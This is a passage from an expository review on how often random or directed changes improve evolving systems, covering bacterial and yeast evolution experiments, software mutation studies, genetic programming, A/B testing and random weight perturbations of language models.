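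Fitness can keep rising while the supply of helpful mutations shrinks, because the supply has not run out and new helpful mutations replace some of those that stop helping. The rate of improvement falls much faster than the supply does. According to the fitted power law, fitness rises by 3.6% in the 1,000 generations after generation 2,000 and by 0.6% in the 1,000 after generation 15,000. That is about a sixfold slowdown, while the share of helpful insertions falls by only a quarter.

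Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from the other factors, especially a fall in the average gain. Johnson, Reddy and Desai (2023), in *Epistasis and evolution*, reach the same conclusion from an experiment by Wünsche and colleagues, who tracked beneficial mutations in Lenski's populations and found that the mutations' average advantage shrank sharply as fitness rose. In the 2013 model of this process, fitness follows a power law if beneficial mutations compete with each other and each brings a smaller advantage in fitter bacteria.

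### Diminishing returns in yeast

Biologists call this second condition diminishing-returns epistasis. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues studied it in yeast in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014). They chose 64 founder strains that differed by only a few mutations but varied in fitness, started ten populations from each, and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations.

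Populations descended from less fit founders improved faster. Differences in the founders' fitness accounted for 46% of the variation in how much the populations gained, other genetic differences between founders accounted for only 4%, and chance and measurement error accounted for the rest.

Fitter strains could improve more slowly because they have fewer beneficial mutations left to acquire, or because each one helps them less. In the first case, their descendants should acquire fewer beneficial mutations. The researchers sequenced 105 evolved strains and found that descendants of fit and unfit founders had acquired about the same number of mutations likely to affect a gene's function.

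They then deleted three genes, one at a time, in strains of different fitness. Each deletion helped less in fitter strains, and all three were roughly neutral in strains about 8% fitter than the common ancestor. Among equally fit strains, a deletion's effect depended little on which mutations the strain already carried.

Diminishing returns affect the average gain well before they affect the hit rate. Suppose a deletion adds 4% to an ancestor's fitness, and this advantage shrinks linearly to zero in strains that are 8% fitter than the ancestor. In a strain that is 4% fitter, the deletion adds 2%. It contributes only a quarter as much to the speed of improvement, but it still counts as a hit, so the hit rate doesn't change until the advantage disappears.

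Fisher's model and the yeast results both link high fitness to slow improvement, but the yeast results are hard to reconcile with the model. In the model, a mutation shifts the traits in a fixed direction, so two strains equally far from the optimum but on different sides of it should benefit differently from the same deletion. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues conclude that the model can't explain why strains of equal fitness are equally able to improve, except possibly if there is only one trait.

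Later, larger studies found the same link between starting fitness and improvement. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* (Persson, Stenberg and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 18,000 populations of yeast strains with changes to single genes. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* compared 230 offspring of a cross between two strains that differ at about 50,000 places in the genome. Starting fitness was a better predictor of how fast the offspring adapted than a model that added up the effects of individual genes.

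### Where the pattern fails

Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, describe diminishing returns as a general trend for beneficial mutations tested in the environment where they were selected. Random mutations follow this trend less reliably. Johnson and Desai (2022), in *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, measured the effects of 91 insertion mutations, most of them harmful, in yeast from different stages of 8,000 to 10,000 generations of evolution. The yeast came from six populations in each of two environments.

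| Environment | Insertions measured often enough | Effect worse in fitter yeast | Effect better in fitter yeast | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich medium, 30°C | 77 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Defined medium, 37°C | 74 | 17 | 13 | 44 |

In the rich medium, the average effect of the insertions worsened as the yeast evolved. In the defined medium at the higher temperature, it did not change consistently, although fitness rose there too. A strain's fitness explained less than a fifth of the variation in a typical insertion's effect. A model that allowed each insertion to interact with particular mutations in particular populations explained about half.

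In *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024) tested about 100 insertion mutations in 42 yeast strains and six environments. The mutations' effects declined as a strain's fitness rose, at nearly the same rate in every environment, but the fitness at which most mutations switched from helpful to harmful depended on the environment. The same strain could therefore have many possible improvements in one environment and few in another.

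The pattern can also fail to hold between distant relatives. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment with four strains of *E. coli*, two of which shared only 57% of their genes. Among mutants of the same strain, the less fit ones improved faster, but this was not true between strains. Fitness is thus a better guide to how much organisms can still improve when their designs are nearly the same.

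### How dependence can produce diminishing returns

*Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (Reddy and Desai, 2021) shows that diminishing returns can arise from many ordinary interactions between mutations, even if the organism isn't approaching a single optimum. A fit organism tends to have more favourable than unfavourable interactions. A mutation that interacts with many other genes will therefore disrupt more of the favourable ones, and this does more damage in fitter organisms.

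The NK model has the same property, because a change replaces some contributions with new random values that average 0.5, however high the old ones were. Suppose a system has 100 parts and each change redraws ten contributions. A random change then lowers the score by about 0.01 on average if the score is 0.6, and by about 0.02 if it is 0.7. Redrawing 20 contributions instead of ten doubles both losses.

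Dependence between parts can therefore make the returns diminish faster. This makes it harder to distinguish a system with little room left to improve from one whose parts have come to depend on each other, since in both cases random changes help less as performance improves.

### Improvements that lose to larger ones

A part of an organism may also stop improving while it could still improve. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*. They studied the translation machinery of *E. coli*, the roughly 200 genes involved in building proteins from genetic instructions. They replaced one of its proteins with versions from other bacteria and a reconstructed ancestral version. Most of the replacements worked less well, so the resulting strains had different degrees of damage to the same machinery.

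They evolved ten populations of each strain for 1,000 generations and sequenced six of the ten. The table shows how many beneficial mutations they found in the translation machinery, excluding large DNA duplications.

| Source of the protein | Initial loss of fitness | Translation mutations per population |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (control) | none | 0 |
| *Salmonella typhimurium* | none | 0 |
| *Yersinia enterocolitica* | 3% | 0 |
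| *Vibrio cholerae* | 19% | 0.8 |
| Reconstructed ancestor | 34% | 1.7 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 35% | 2.0 |

The more damaged the machinery was, the more beneficial mutations it acquired. But once about one of these mutations had taken over a population, the machinery essentially stopped improving, while other parts of the cell kept improving.

Several observations suggest that the translation machinery could still have been improved. In three populations, a second helpful translation mutation was spreading when bacteria with beneficial mutations elsewhere displaced the bacteria carrying it. Three of the six sequenced populations with the *Vibrio* protein never completed a repair, although others with the same damage did. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria with undamaged machinery still acquired beneficial mutations in translation genes.

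Venkataram and colleagues call this evolutionary stalling. It results from clonal interference, in which beneficial mutations in different individuals compete and those with small advantages usually lose. The first repairs to badly damaged machinery raised fitness enough to win; two that the researchers tested individually raised it by 6.5% and 8.2%. Later repairs were probably smaller or rarer, and mutations elsewhere outcompeted them.

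Stalling left the populations an estimated 0.5% to 19% less fit than they could have been. The upper figure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that no mutation outside the known translation genes repaired any of the damage.

Stalling lowers the chance that a beneficial mutation survives, so one part can stop improving even though mutations to it are as likely to help as before. Someone who counted only the mutations that survived would wrongly conclude that no improvements to that part were available.

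The damaged strains also provide a clear exception to diminishing returns. One mutation, in the gene *ybeD*, raised fitness by 5.9% in the strain with the *Vibrio* protein but was strongly harmful in the less fit strain with the *Pseudomonas* protein. It had no detectable effect in the strain with the ancestral protein, which was about as unfit as the strain with the *Pseudomonas* protein.

### New kinds of mutation

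*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which *E. coli* strains with different mutation biases had different shares of beneficial mutations.

DNA's four letters form two chemically similar pairs, A with G and C with T. A transition replaces a letter with the other member of its pair, and a transversion replaces it with a letter from the other pair. Each letter has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so two-thirds of single-letter changes would be transversions if all changes were equally likely. In ordinary *E. coli* the share is only 46%. A larger share of the possible transitions than of the possible transversions should therefore have already occurred in the species, leaving more beneficial transversions that have not yet occurred.

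The researchers deleted DNA repair genes to create six strains, in which the share of transversions ranged from 3% to 98%. To collect mutations with little interference from selection, they started each new culture from a randomly chosen colony. They then measured how about 100 single mutations per strain affected growth in a rich medium and in one with glucose.

The share of beneficial mutations was about 2.5 to 12 times as high in the two strains that mostly produced transversions as in the four that mostly produced transitions. Differences in starting fitness did not explain the result. Sane and colleagues infer that ordinary *E. coli* has a finite set of beneficial mutations that evolution has partly used up.

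One of the strains mutated about 250 times as often as ordinary *E. coli*. If the same share of its mutations had been beneficial, it would have produced about 250 times as many beneficial mutations per generation. In the rich medium, the researchers estimated that it produced about 650 times as many, because a larger share of its mutations were beneficial.

Not all of the evidence fits the explanation. Some of the strains also reversed another bias of *E. coli*, its tendency to replace G and C with A and T. The researchers' earlier simulations had predicted that this would raise the beneficial share too, but it had no effect. They suggest that bacteria may have reversed this bias so often that they have already explored both directions. It is also possible that transversions are more often beneficial in *E. coli* for reasons unrelated to its history. Repeating the experiment in a species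 that has long favoured transversions could test this, because transitions should be the better source of improvements there if the historical explanation is right.

The share of mutations that were beneficial was also surprisingly high in each strain. In one strain, the median mutation raised growth in glucose by 6.3%, so more than half of its mutations counted as beneficial. The researchers measured the maximum growth rate in pure cultures, which is only one component of success in competition, so the differences between strains are more informative than the absolute shares.

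If the explanation is right, the room for improvement depends on which kinds of mutation are available as well as on the organism. The same bacterium could have few beneficial transitions left but many more beneficial transversions.

### Room for improvement and complexity

The clearest evidence that mutations become less likely to help near an optimum comes from comparing almost identical organisms. Venkataram and colleagues' strains initially differed in one protein, so a difference in complexity can hardly explain why only the badly damaged strains acquired helpful mutations in the translation machinery. In Lenski's populations, mutations also became less likely to help over time, without any obvious increase in the number of traits.

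But complexity may also have changed in those populations. In most of the evolved lines that Couce and colleagues examined, more genes had become essential for growth than had stopped being essential, which may mean the bacteria depended more on particular parts. One of the 12 populations also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use.

Under Fisher's formula, the fall in the share of helpful insertions from 6.8% to 3.2%, taken at face value, corresponds to a 20% reduction in the distance to the optimum. A rise of about 54% in the number of traits at an unchanged distance would have the same effect, so an increase in traits would be hard to detect from that share alone. The measured gains in fitness show that the bacteria moved closer to the optimum, but they don't rule out a contribution from added traits.

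These experiments also do not compare simple and complex organisms with equal room to improve. Such a comparison would be difficult, because no one knows how far Lenski's bacteria are from their optimum, even after 60,000 generations.

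## Random edits and tested changes in computer programs

Deleting one bracket can stop a program from running, so a random edit to code might seem far more likely to do harm than a random mutation in an organism. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested this view by making random edits to 22 programs, from sorting routines of about 30 lines to an audio encoder of 59,000 lines.

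Each edit copied a statement to another place, deleted a statement or swapped two statements. The researchers edited both the code that programmers write and the assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. They edited only code that a program's tests run, because a change to code that the tests never run would always look harmless. An edited program survived if it compiled and passed every test.

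On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest share for any original program was 21.2%. Schulte and colleagues call this share a program's mutational robustness. It measures how often an edit is neutral, not how often it helps, because the original programs already passed all their tests and no edit could score higher.

### How far weak tests inflate the figure

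An edited program can also survive because its tests miss the damage. Schulte and colleagues therefore compared programs whose tests differed in quality.

| Programs | Tests | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting routines | cover all of the code | 26.7% |
| Four benchmark programs from research on testing | 1,600 to 13,500 tests each | 29.8% |
| Fourteen programs in practical use | cover 38% of statements on average | 43.7% |

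Weak tests can greatly inflate the share of edits that survive. When the only test of one sorting routine was whether it ran without crashing, 84.8% of edits survived, compared with about 27% under proper tests. For the audio encoder, 22% of assembly edits survived one set of tests and 72% survived another.

But when the researchers examined 35 surviving versions of the same sorting routine by hand, all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve only changed the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that made no difference to the result, and six did some unnecessary work. A quarter therefore seems a fair estimate of the share of these edits that are harmless in small, well-tested programs. The practical programs were larger and had weaker tests, so either difference could explain their higher figure.

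A program can also become more robust without getting better at its task. Schulte and colleagues put one sorting routine through 250 rounds of random edits, keeping only neutral ones. This increased the share of further edits that the routine could survive, even when the researchers didn't allow it to get longer.

### Random edits that repair bugs

To find out how often random edits help, the researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back the tests that would reveal them. They collected 5,000 surviving, randomly edited versions of each program and ran the hidden tests. On average, 18.8 of the 5,000 fixed at least one bug. Including the edits that did not survive, between one and two random edits in a thousand fixed a bug.

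The repair counts do not clearly show that random edits are less likely to fix larger programs. The two programs with the most lines of source code had no repairs, but the third largest had 14, and one of the smallest had none. An edit did not have to be at the bug to fix it, since 88% of the repairs were more than five lines away.

Room for improvement had a clearer effect. When the researchers planted up to 15 bugs in one program, the number that random edits repaired rose almost in proportion to the number planted, with a correlation of 0.95.

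### Larger programs and longer changes

Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, made a million random changes to ten Java projects, the largest of which had 497,000 lines. They edited the methods (named blocks of code) that ran most often during testing. Of 61,066 different single-statement edits, 15,946 compiled and 10,312 passed the tests, or about 17% of all the edits and 65% of those that compiled. Most of the failed edits broke the rules of the language, which the compiler checks before the program runs.

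A typical method had only one test, so some of the survivors were probably faulty. Deletions survived most often, about 30% of the time, which could mean that the deleted code was unnecessary or that nobody had tested what it did.

Petke and colleagues also tested several properties of methods, including the number of statements and the number of possible paths through the code, but none correlated strongly with how well a method tolerated edits. This is evidence against a simple effect of size, at least for individual methods.

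The share of changes that survived fell from 12–34% with one statement edit to 2–6% with five. It would have fallen further if the edits were independent, since even a 34% chance of surviving each edit would leave only a 0.5% chance of surviving all five. One reason is that all five edits were in the same method, and some methods tolerate edits better than others. Later edits also sometimes undo earlier damage. In one case, an edit stopped the program from compiling by deleting the line that created a variable, and a later edit deleted the only line that used the variable. About a fifth of the surviving changes with several edits included some repair.

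### Simple and complex digital organisms

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999) compares simple and complex organisms that evolved in a system called Avida. The complex organisms received extra computing time for performing mathematical operations, while selection favoured the simple ones only for copying themselves quickly.

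Lenski and his co-authors introduced millions of single and multiple mutations and measured the effect on fitness. On average, a single mutation did less harm to the complex programs than to the simple ones. Several mutations together usually did less damage than their separate effects predicted, and this effect was especially important in the complex programs. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, reports that Lenski's earlier work on bacteria had also contradicted the theory that mutations tend to worsen each other's harm.

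Wilke and Adami, in *Interaction between directional epistasis and average mutational effects*, give the formula that the experiment used for average fitness after *m* mutations:

fitness = e^(−α*m*^β)

Here α measures the harm from one mutation, and β measures how further mutations add to it. If β is 1, mutations act independently, and with an α of 0.5, fitness falls to 61% of its original level after one mutation and 14% after four. With the same α and a β of 0.8, fitness still falls to 61% after one mutation, but only to 22% after four.

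These results do not show that complexity itself protects a program, because the complex programs also tended to be longer. The 87 complex programs had between 20 and 314 instructions, whereas more than half of the 87 simple ones had 14 to 16. Wilke and Adami found that the harm from a mutation was correlated with both length and fitness. Most instructions in a very short program may be essential for copying, while a longer program can lose the ability to perform a rewarded operation and still reproduce.

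Robustness can also evolve in response to mutation itself. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami let digital organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. The average harm from a mutation fell until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations were neutral.

### Why errors disappear in deeply nested programs

Genetic programming evolves programs through random changes and selection. The programs are often trees, in which each operation combines the results of the branches below it and passes one value up towards the root, where the output appears. Langdon inserted a random value into the calculations of such trees 9.7 million times as they ran, and in 99.7% of cases the resulting error never reached the output (*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, 2022).

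Errors disappear because many operations discard information. Suppose a shop's program checks whether an order exceeds £100. If an error raises the total from £60 to £61, the answer is still no, and every later step that uses the answer runs normally. Rounding a number or taking the larger of two numbers can hide an error in the same way.

Each further operation is another chance for the error to disappear. In Langdon's trees, the effect of errors fell exponentially with depth, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). Roughly 72% to 82% of the disruption passed through each level, and 0.1% to 2% remained after 20 levels.

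A random edit to a larger tree is more likely to have no effect because it is more likely to land far from the output. If every operation has two branches, about half of the tree is in the bottom layer and three-quarters is in the bottom two, and these layers get farther from the output as the tree grows.

Fewer edits affect the output of a deep program than of a shallow one, so both helpful and harmful edits are rarer. Suppose half of all edits to a shallow program affect its output, and 2% of those help and the rest do harm. Then 1% of all edits help and 49% do harm. If only 0.5% of edits to a deep program affect its output, and again 2% of those help, then 0.01% of all edits help and 0.49% do harm. Both shares are a hundred times lower. In Fisher's model, by contrast, a smaller share of helpful changes always means a larger share of harmful ones.

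The effect occurs even without evolution and with thorough tests. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) describes randomly generated formulas with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications, in which many small changes had little or no effect. Langdon, Petke and Clark found that changes deep inside such formulas usually go undetected even with many tests. Evolution can add to the effect. Some evolved trees in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) contain whole branches that produce the same value whatever their inputs, so many edits inside those branches change nothing.

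Errors can also go undetected in ordinary software. *Percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, cites a study of single-bit flips caused by radiation, over 80% of which had no detectable effect on a program's behaviour. Langdon's 99.7% is still a poor guide to ordinary software, because it comes from unusually deep trees and from temporary errors in a calculation, not from lasting edits to the code.

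### Whether fitness keeps rising

Lenski's long experiment with bacteria inspired a similar one with programs. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs for up to 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The programs were lists of instructions instead of trees, and grew to 4 million instructions. Fitness kept rising, typically with hundreds of improvements in the later stages of a run.

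That is far more than the record-breaking baseline. If each candidate were drawn independently, a run would produce on average about 0.7 new records in its second half and 2.3 in its last nine-tenths. Evolved programs do better because each new candidate is a modified copy of one that already works. Miconi (2008) similarly argues in *Evolution and Complexity* that randomly altering a working clock is much more likely to produce another working clock than randomly assembling gears is.

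Large programs may still improve more slowly. The long, fit programs in these runs were typically robust to random mutation. In separate work on large formulas, Langdon argues that information loss slows the evolution of complex programs. Langdon suggests considering depth when choosing where to make a change. The long runs can't show how much size matters by itself, because a program late in a run may be both longer and closer to the best possible predictions.

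### Success rates of tested changes at web companies

Large web companies test many changes by showing the old version of a product to some users and the new version to others. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of how many tested ideas improve the measure the company cares about, and calculates how many apparent successes would be false.

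| Company or product | Ideas that help | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

People chose all these changes because they expected them to help, so the success rates don't show how often random modifications would help. They mainly reflect how much room for improvement is left and how good people are at finding it. The low rates for Bing and Airbnb search are consistent with teams having already made most of the easy improvements to these heavily optimised products. But Kohavi and colleagues warn that companies may count successes differently, and the figures don't account for the size of the software.

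Even directed changes often do harm. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft had a positive effect, a third made no significant difference and a third had a negative effect.

When fewer ideas help, test results also become less trustworthy. The calculation assumes that a test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly approves 2.5% of ideas that have no effect. Out of 1,000 ideas at Airbnb's success rate, 80 would help, and the tests would detect 64 of them. The tests would also approve 23 of the other 920, so about a quarter of the 87 apparent successes would be false. Reducing the error rate from 2.5% to 0.5% would cut the false successes to about five, but the company would need to test each idea on more users to detect as many real improvements.

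Testing many ideas can be worthwhile even if few succeed. AB Tasty, which sells testing software, reports in *1000 experiments club ronny kohavi* that 20 of 250 ideas for Airbnb search succeeded. The 20 successful ideas together raised the share of visitors who made a booking by 6%, an average of about 0.3% each.

### Edits proposed by AI models

Language models can now propose directed changes in an evolutionary search, in place of random edits, but these changes can still break a program. *A2DEPT* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs made of many interdependent functions, where one syntax error or missing reference can make the whole program unusable. The system therefore divides each program into functions and lets the model change only some of them, leaving the basic ones fixed.

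Large edits can make a program worse even if it still runs. *Organon* (2026) reports on a system that evolves programs for optimisation problems and also revises its own search procedure. In one run, a rule requiring structural changes to the best programs led to large edits that made them worse. The system detected the problem when it compared improvement rates for edits of different sizes, and it then limited the size of changes to its best programs.

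This fits Fisher's prediction that large steps rarely help a system already close to its optimum, although a language model doesn't choose its edits at random. Organon compares edits by their own size, not by the size of the program, so it can't show whether proposed edits succeed less often in larger programs.

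## Random changes to the weights of neural networks

A large language model has billions of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pretraining sets them by making the model predict huge amounts of text, and developers usually then adjust them for particular tasks.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes to all of a language model's weights often raise its score, and do so more often in larger models. This is the clearest result against the prediction that random changes become less likely to help as systems grow. Under Fisher's model, such changes would have almost no chance of helping if every weight counted as a separate trait.

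### More improvements around larger models

Gan and Isola added a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. They then measured what they call solution density, the probability that the changed model beats the original by at least a chosen margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*]

Here θ is the original weights, ε is the random numbers and *s* is the benchmark score. With a margin of zero, solution density is the hit rate, except that it counts ties as successes.

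The tested models were language models from the Qwen2.5 family with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school-level math word problems. In another, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of 500 random changes that matched or beat the original model's score rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

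The noise per weight was the same for every model, so the total length of the change grew with the square root of the number of weights. The largest model has 64 times as many weights as the smallest, so its random steps were eight times as long. Letting steps grow with the size of the system is the less favourable of the two assumptions about step length in Fisher's model, so the hit rate should have fallen sharply.

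Some of the rise from 0% to around 60% may only mean that larger models tolerate random weight changes better. In the main density measurements, the models chose their words partly at random, so their scores varied from run to run. A model unaffected by the weight changes would still match or beat its earlier score about half the time, so the rise could come largely from harmful changes becoming neutral. But the share of changes that raised accuracy by at least 5% also increased steadily with model size. Ties can't explain that increase, and luck explains it less easily.

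### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned this finding into a training method, RandOpt. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. All 50 copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt uses the most common answer.

With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in most settings. It raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%, compared with about 83% for PPO or GRPO. Some of that advantage comes from voting, because the PPO and GRPO models answered each question only once. Voting over 50 answers from the unchanged model raised its accuracy to 82.5%.

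The method failed on GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, helped a little at 0.5 billion, and helped much more from about 1.5 billion. Above that size, the gains shrank as the original models got better at the task. The gains also levelled off as the number of copies rose. On models that had not been pretrained, the method scored near zero at every size. Gan and Isola suggest that further improvement may require larger changes to the weights, among which helpful ones could be rare again.

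(By mistake, their program gave groups of weights with the same layout identical noise. In a check with fully independent noise, RandOpt scored 55.6% on Countdown instead of 54.0%, so the error seems to matter little.)

### What counts as an improvement

A change that improves a model on one benchmark may make it worse at something else, much as a pleiotropic mutation can improve one trait and harm another. Gan and Isola scored 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, classifying chemical reactions and putting the sentences of a story in order. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

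To measure this, Gan and Isola ranked the changes on each task, averaged the correlations between the rankings and subtracted the result from 1. The value is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that larger models have more specialised variants around them, but the value could also rise because noise does less general damage to larger models. Noise that badly damages a small model will lower all seven scores together, which makes the rankings agree. With less of this damage, the rankings will diverge even if much of the remaining variation in scores is measurement error.

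Better scores also don't always mean better reasoning. On GSM8K, a strict checker marks a correct answer as wrong if the model puts it in the wrong place. When Gan and Isola broke down the 3-billion-weight model's gains under such a checker, 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under the strict checker, compared with 79.8% in their main comparison. GRPO's gains also came partly from fixing the format.

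A random change that only fixes the format of a model's answers still counts towards the hit rate. But such a fix is much easier to find than an improvement in reasoning, so random changes will look unusually productive on a benchmark where many answers fail because of their format.

### Gains that shrink on new problems

If a search tries 1,000 random changes and keeps the best, some of that change's score is luck. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of the gain remained on new problems. The table shows the results for the best of 1,000 changes, averaged over five searches.

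| Benchmark | Weights in model | Gain on problems used for selection | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.5 billion | 8.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 13.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Countdown | 3 billion | 13.7 points | 3.4 points |
| GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 4.3 points | 0.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 7.3 points | 4.6 points |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 1.5 billion | 5.3 points | −1.2 points |

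The gains were smaller on new problems in every case, and on MATH-500 the chosen model did slightly worse than the original. Web companies face the same problem when few of their ideas work and many apparent successes are false. The problem remained when the researchers replaced random guessing with a method that uses earlier results to choose the next change. That method reached higher scores on the problems used for selection, but on MATH-500 its choices also did worse than the original on new problems.

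These results are about the best change out of many, not the share of all changes that help. But they show that a high solution density on a small set of problems can overstate how many changes would help in general.

### Random biases on a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from RandOpt and then tested whether they depend on changing the weights. A language model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one. The researchers left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each of these scores. Each copy of the model had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every word it generated and every question. One copy might always give "therefore" a slightly higher score and "maybe" a slightly lower one.

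Selecting the best copies and letting them vote then worked about as well as RandOpt. With 5,000 copies for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs. Of the other six, the biases did better on three and worse on three. Changing a single part of one layer also produced at least 85% of RandOpt's gain in a 7-billion-weight model on Countdown.

Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied outputs, selection and voting, and don't require a neighbourhood full of specialised models. For strong models, varied outputs and voting explain most of the gain by themselves. Selection matters more for weak models, though it can reward very shallow changes. On the chemistry task, both methods raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly what a program would score by always naming the most common type of reaction.

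This challenges the explanation more than it challenges the hit rate, because a random bias on the outputs is also a random modification, and it also helped. Dufour and colleagues list rising density as one of the three main claims behind the original interpretation, but they did not test how density changes with model size. Their language experiments used models with up to 7 billion weights, and they write that their results do not rule out useful structure around the pretrained weights.

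Some of their measurements support a high density in the 7-billion-weight model. When they changed any one of several components in its first layer, 92% to 98% of the changed models beat the original on the 200 selection problems. Such a high rate may mean that the original has a tendency that lowers its score and is easily disrupted, or that it was unlucky on those problems.

The improvements look small in a test on 200 new Countdown problems. The original model solved 67.7%, models with random changes averaged 69.4%, and those chosen for their high scores averaged 69.7%. Random changes didn't reduce accuracy on average, but the 1.7-point gain amounts to only three or four problems, and choosing the high scorers added only another 0.3 points.

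### Abilities the model already has

Random changes may work because they switch on abilities that pretraining has already created. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this idea by training one list of numbers for each layer of a model and adding it to that layer's output. The added numbers are the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model's computation.

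Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this adjustment raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable numbers. The adjustment can store some new information, such as an arbitrary lookup table, but on these tasks it seems mainly to bring out what the models learned in pretraining. The researchers also tested it on a 7-billion-weight model at different stages of pretraining. It helped the model classify text early on, but on science questions the adjusted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until much later.

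Gröger and colleagues then measured how precise the push has to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or repeating the input, they changed the strength or direction of the trained push. Typically, at least half of the benefit remained when the push was 0.61 to 1.86 times its original strength, or when it was turned by up to 50 degrees. The wider this range of strengths and directions is, the more likely a random change to the weights is to fall within it.

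A test of that prediction used 300 random changes to the weights of each model. The 20 changes with the highest scores for each behaviour were then checked on new examples. For the models and behaviours with the narrowest regions, none of the selected changes still helped. For those with the widest, at least one did in 17% of cases. In the eight models where any selected change still helped, the correlation between the width of the region and the share of selected changes that still helped was 0.43.

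This moderately supports the explanation. The researchers counted successes among the best 20 changes, so their figures aren't hit rates for all random changes. They also measured the regions by altering layer outputs but then searched by altering weights, and the two spaces may not have the same geometry. The analysis compares behaviours of different difficulty, so it does not show that regions get wider as models grow.

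### Few directions that matter

A network with billions of weights does not necessarily have billions of traits in Fisher's sense. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues studied the intrinsic dimension of neural networks, which is roughly the number of random directions in which the weights must be free to move for training to work well. It can be far smaller than the number of weights. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found that adapting a pretrained language model to a new task often works when the weights can move in only a small random set of directions. In a 2026 experiment that Cendra and colleagues cite, a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after training that adjusted only 13 numbers.

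Suppose that a model's score on some task depends on only *k* directions, so that moving the model any distance in the others has no effect. Fisher's formula still applies, but with *k* in place of the number of weights. If the model is at distance 1 from its optimum and a random change shifts it by about 0.01 in each direction, 48% of changes help when *k* is 10, 31% when *k* is 100, and fewer than one in a million when *k* is 1,000. Adding irrelevant weights to the model would not change these figures.

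The same reasoning that applies to the effective dimension of organisms explains how a model with a huge number of weights can have a high hit rate. But the hit rate would rise with model size only if larger models had fewer relevant directions or more room to improve. There is some evidence that they have fewer relevant directions. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Liang, Song and colleagues argue that a small number of directions dominate the gains from fine-tuning. Cognizant, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), that the effective number of curved directions is lower in larger models.

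Whether random changes help also depends on where the weights start. Pretraining reduces a model's average error over a wide variety of text, so the weights can be close to the best compromise without being the best for any single task. Gan and Isola describe the larger models as sitting in a valley of accuracy on particular tasks, with more accurate weights nearby. That would also allow random changes to help more than half the time. They can't in Fisher's model, because the score falls with distance from a single peak.

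Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that continues curves, such as waves, straight lines and sawtooth shapes. They made 1,000 random changes to its weights and looked for versions that could continue a straight line.

| Pretraining | Original network on straight lines | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails | none of them useful |
| several types of curve | unreliable | some continue the line well |
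| straight lines only | almost perfect | nothing left to improve |

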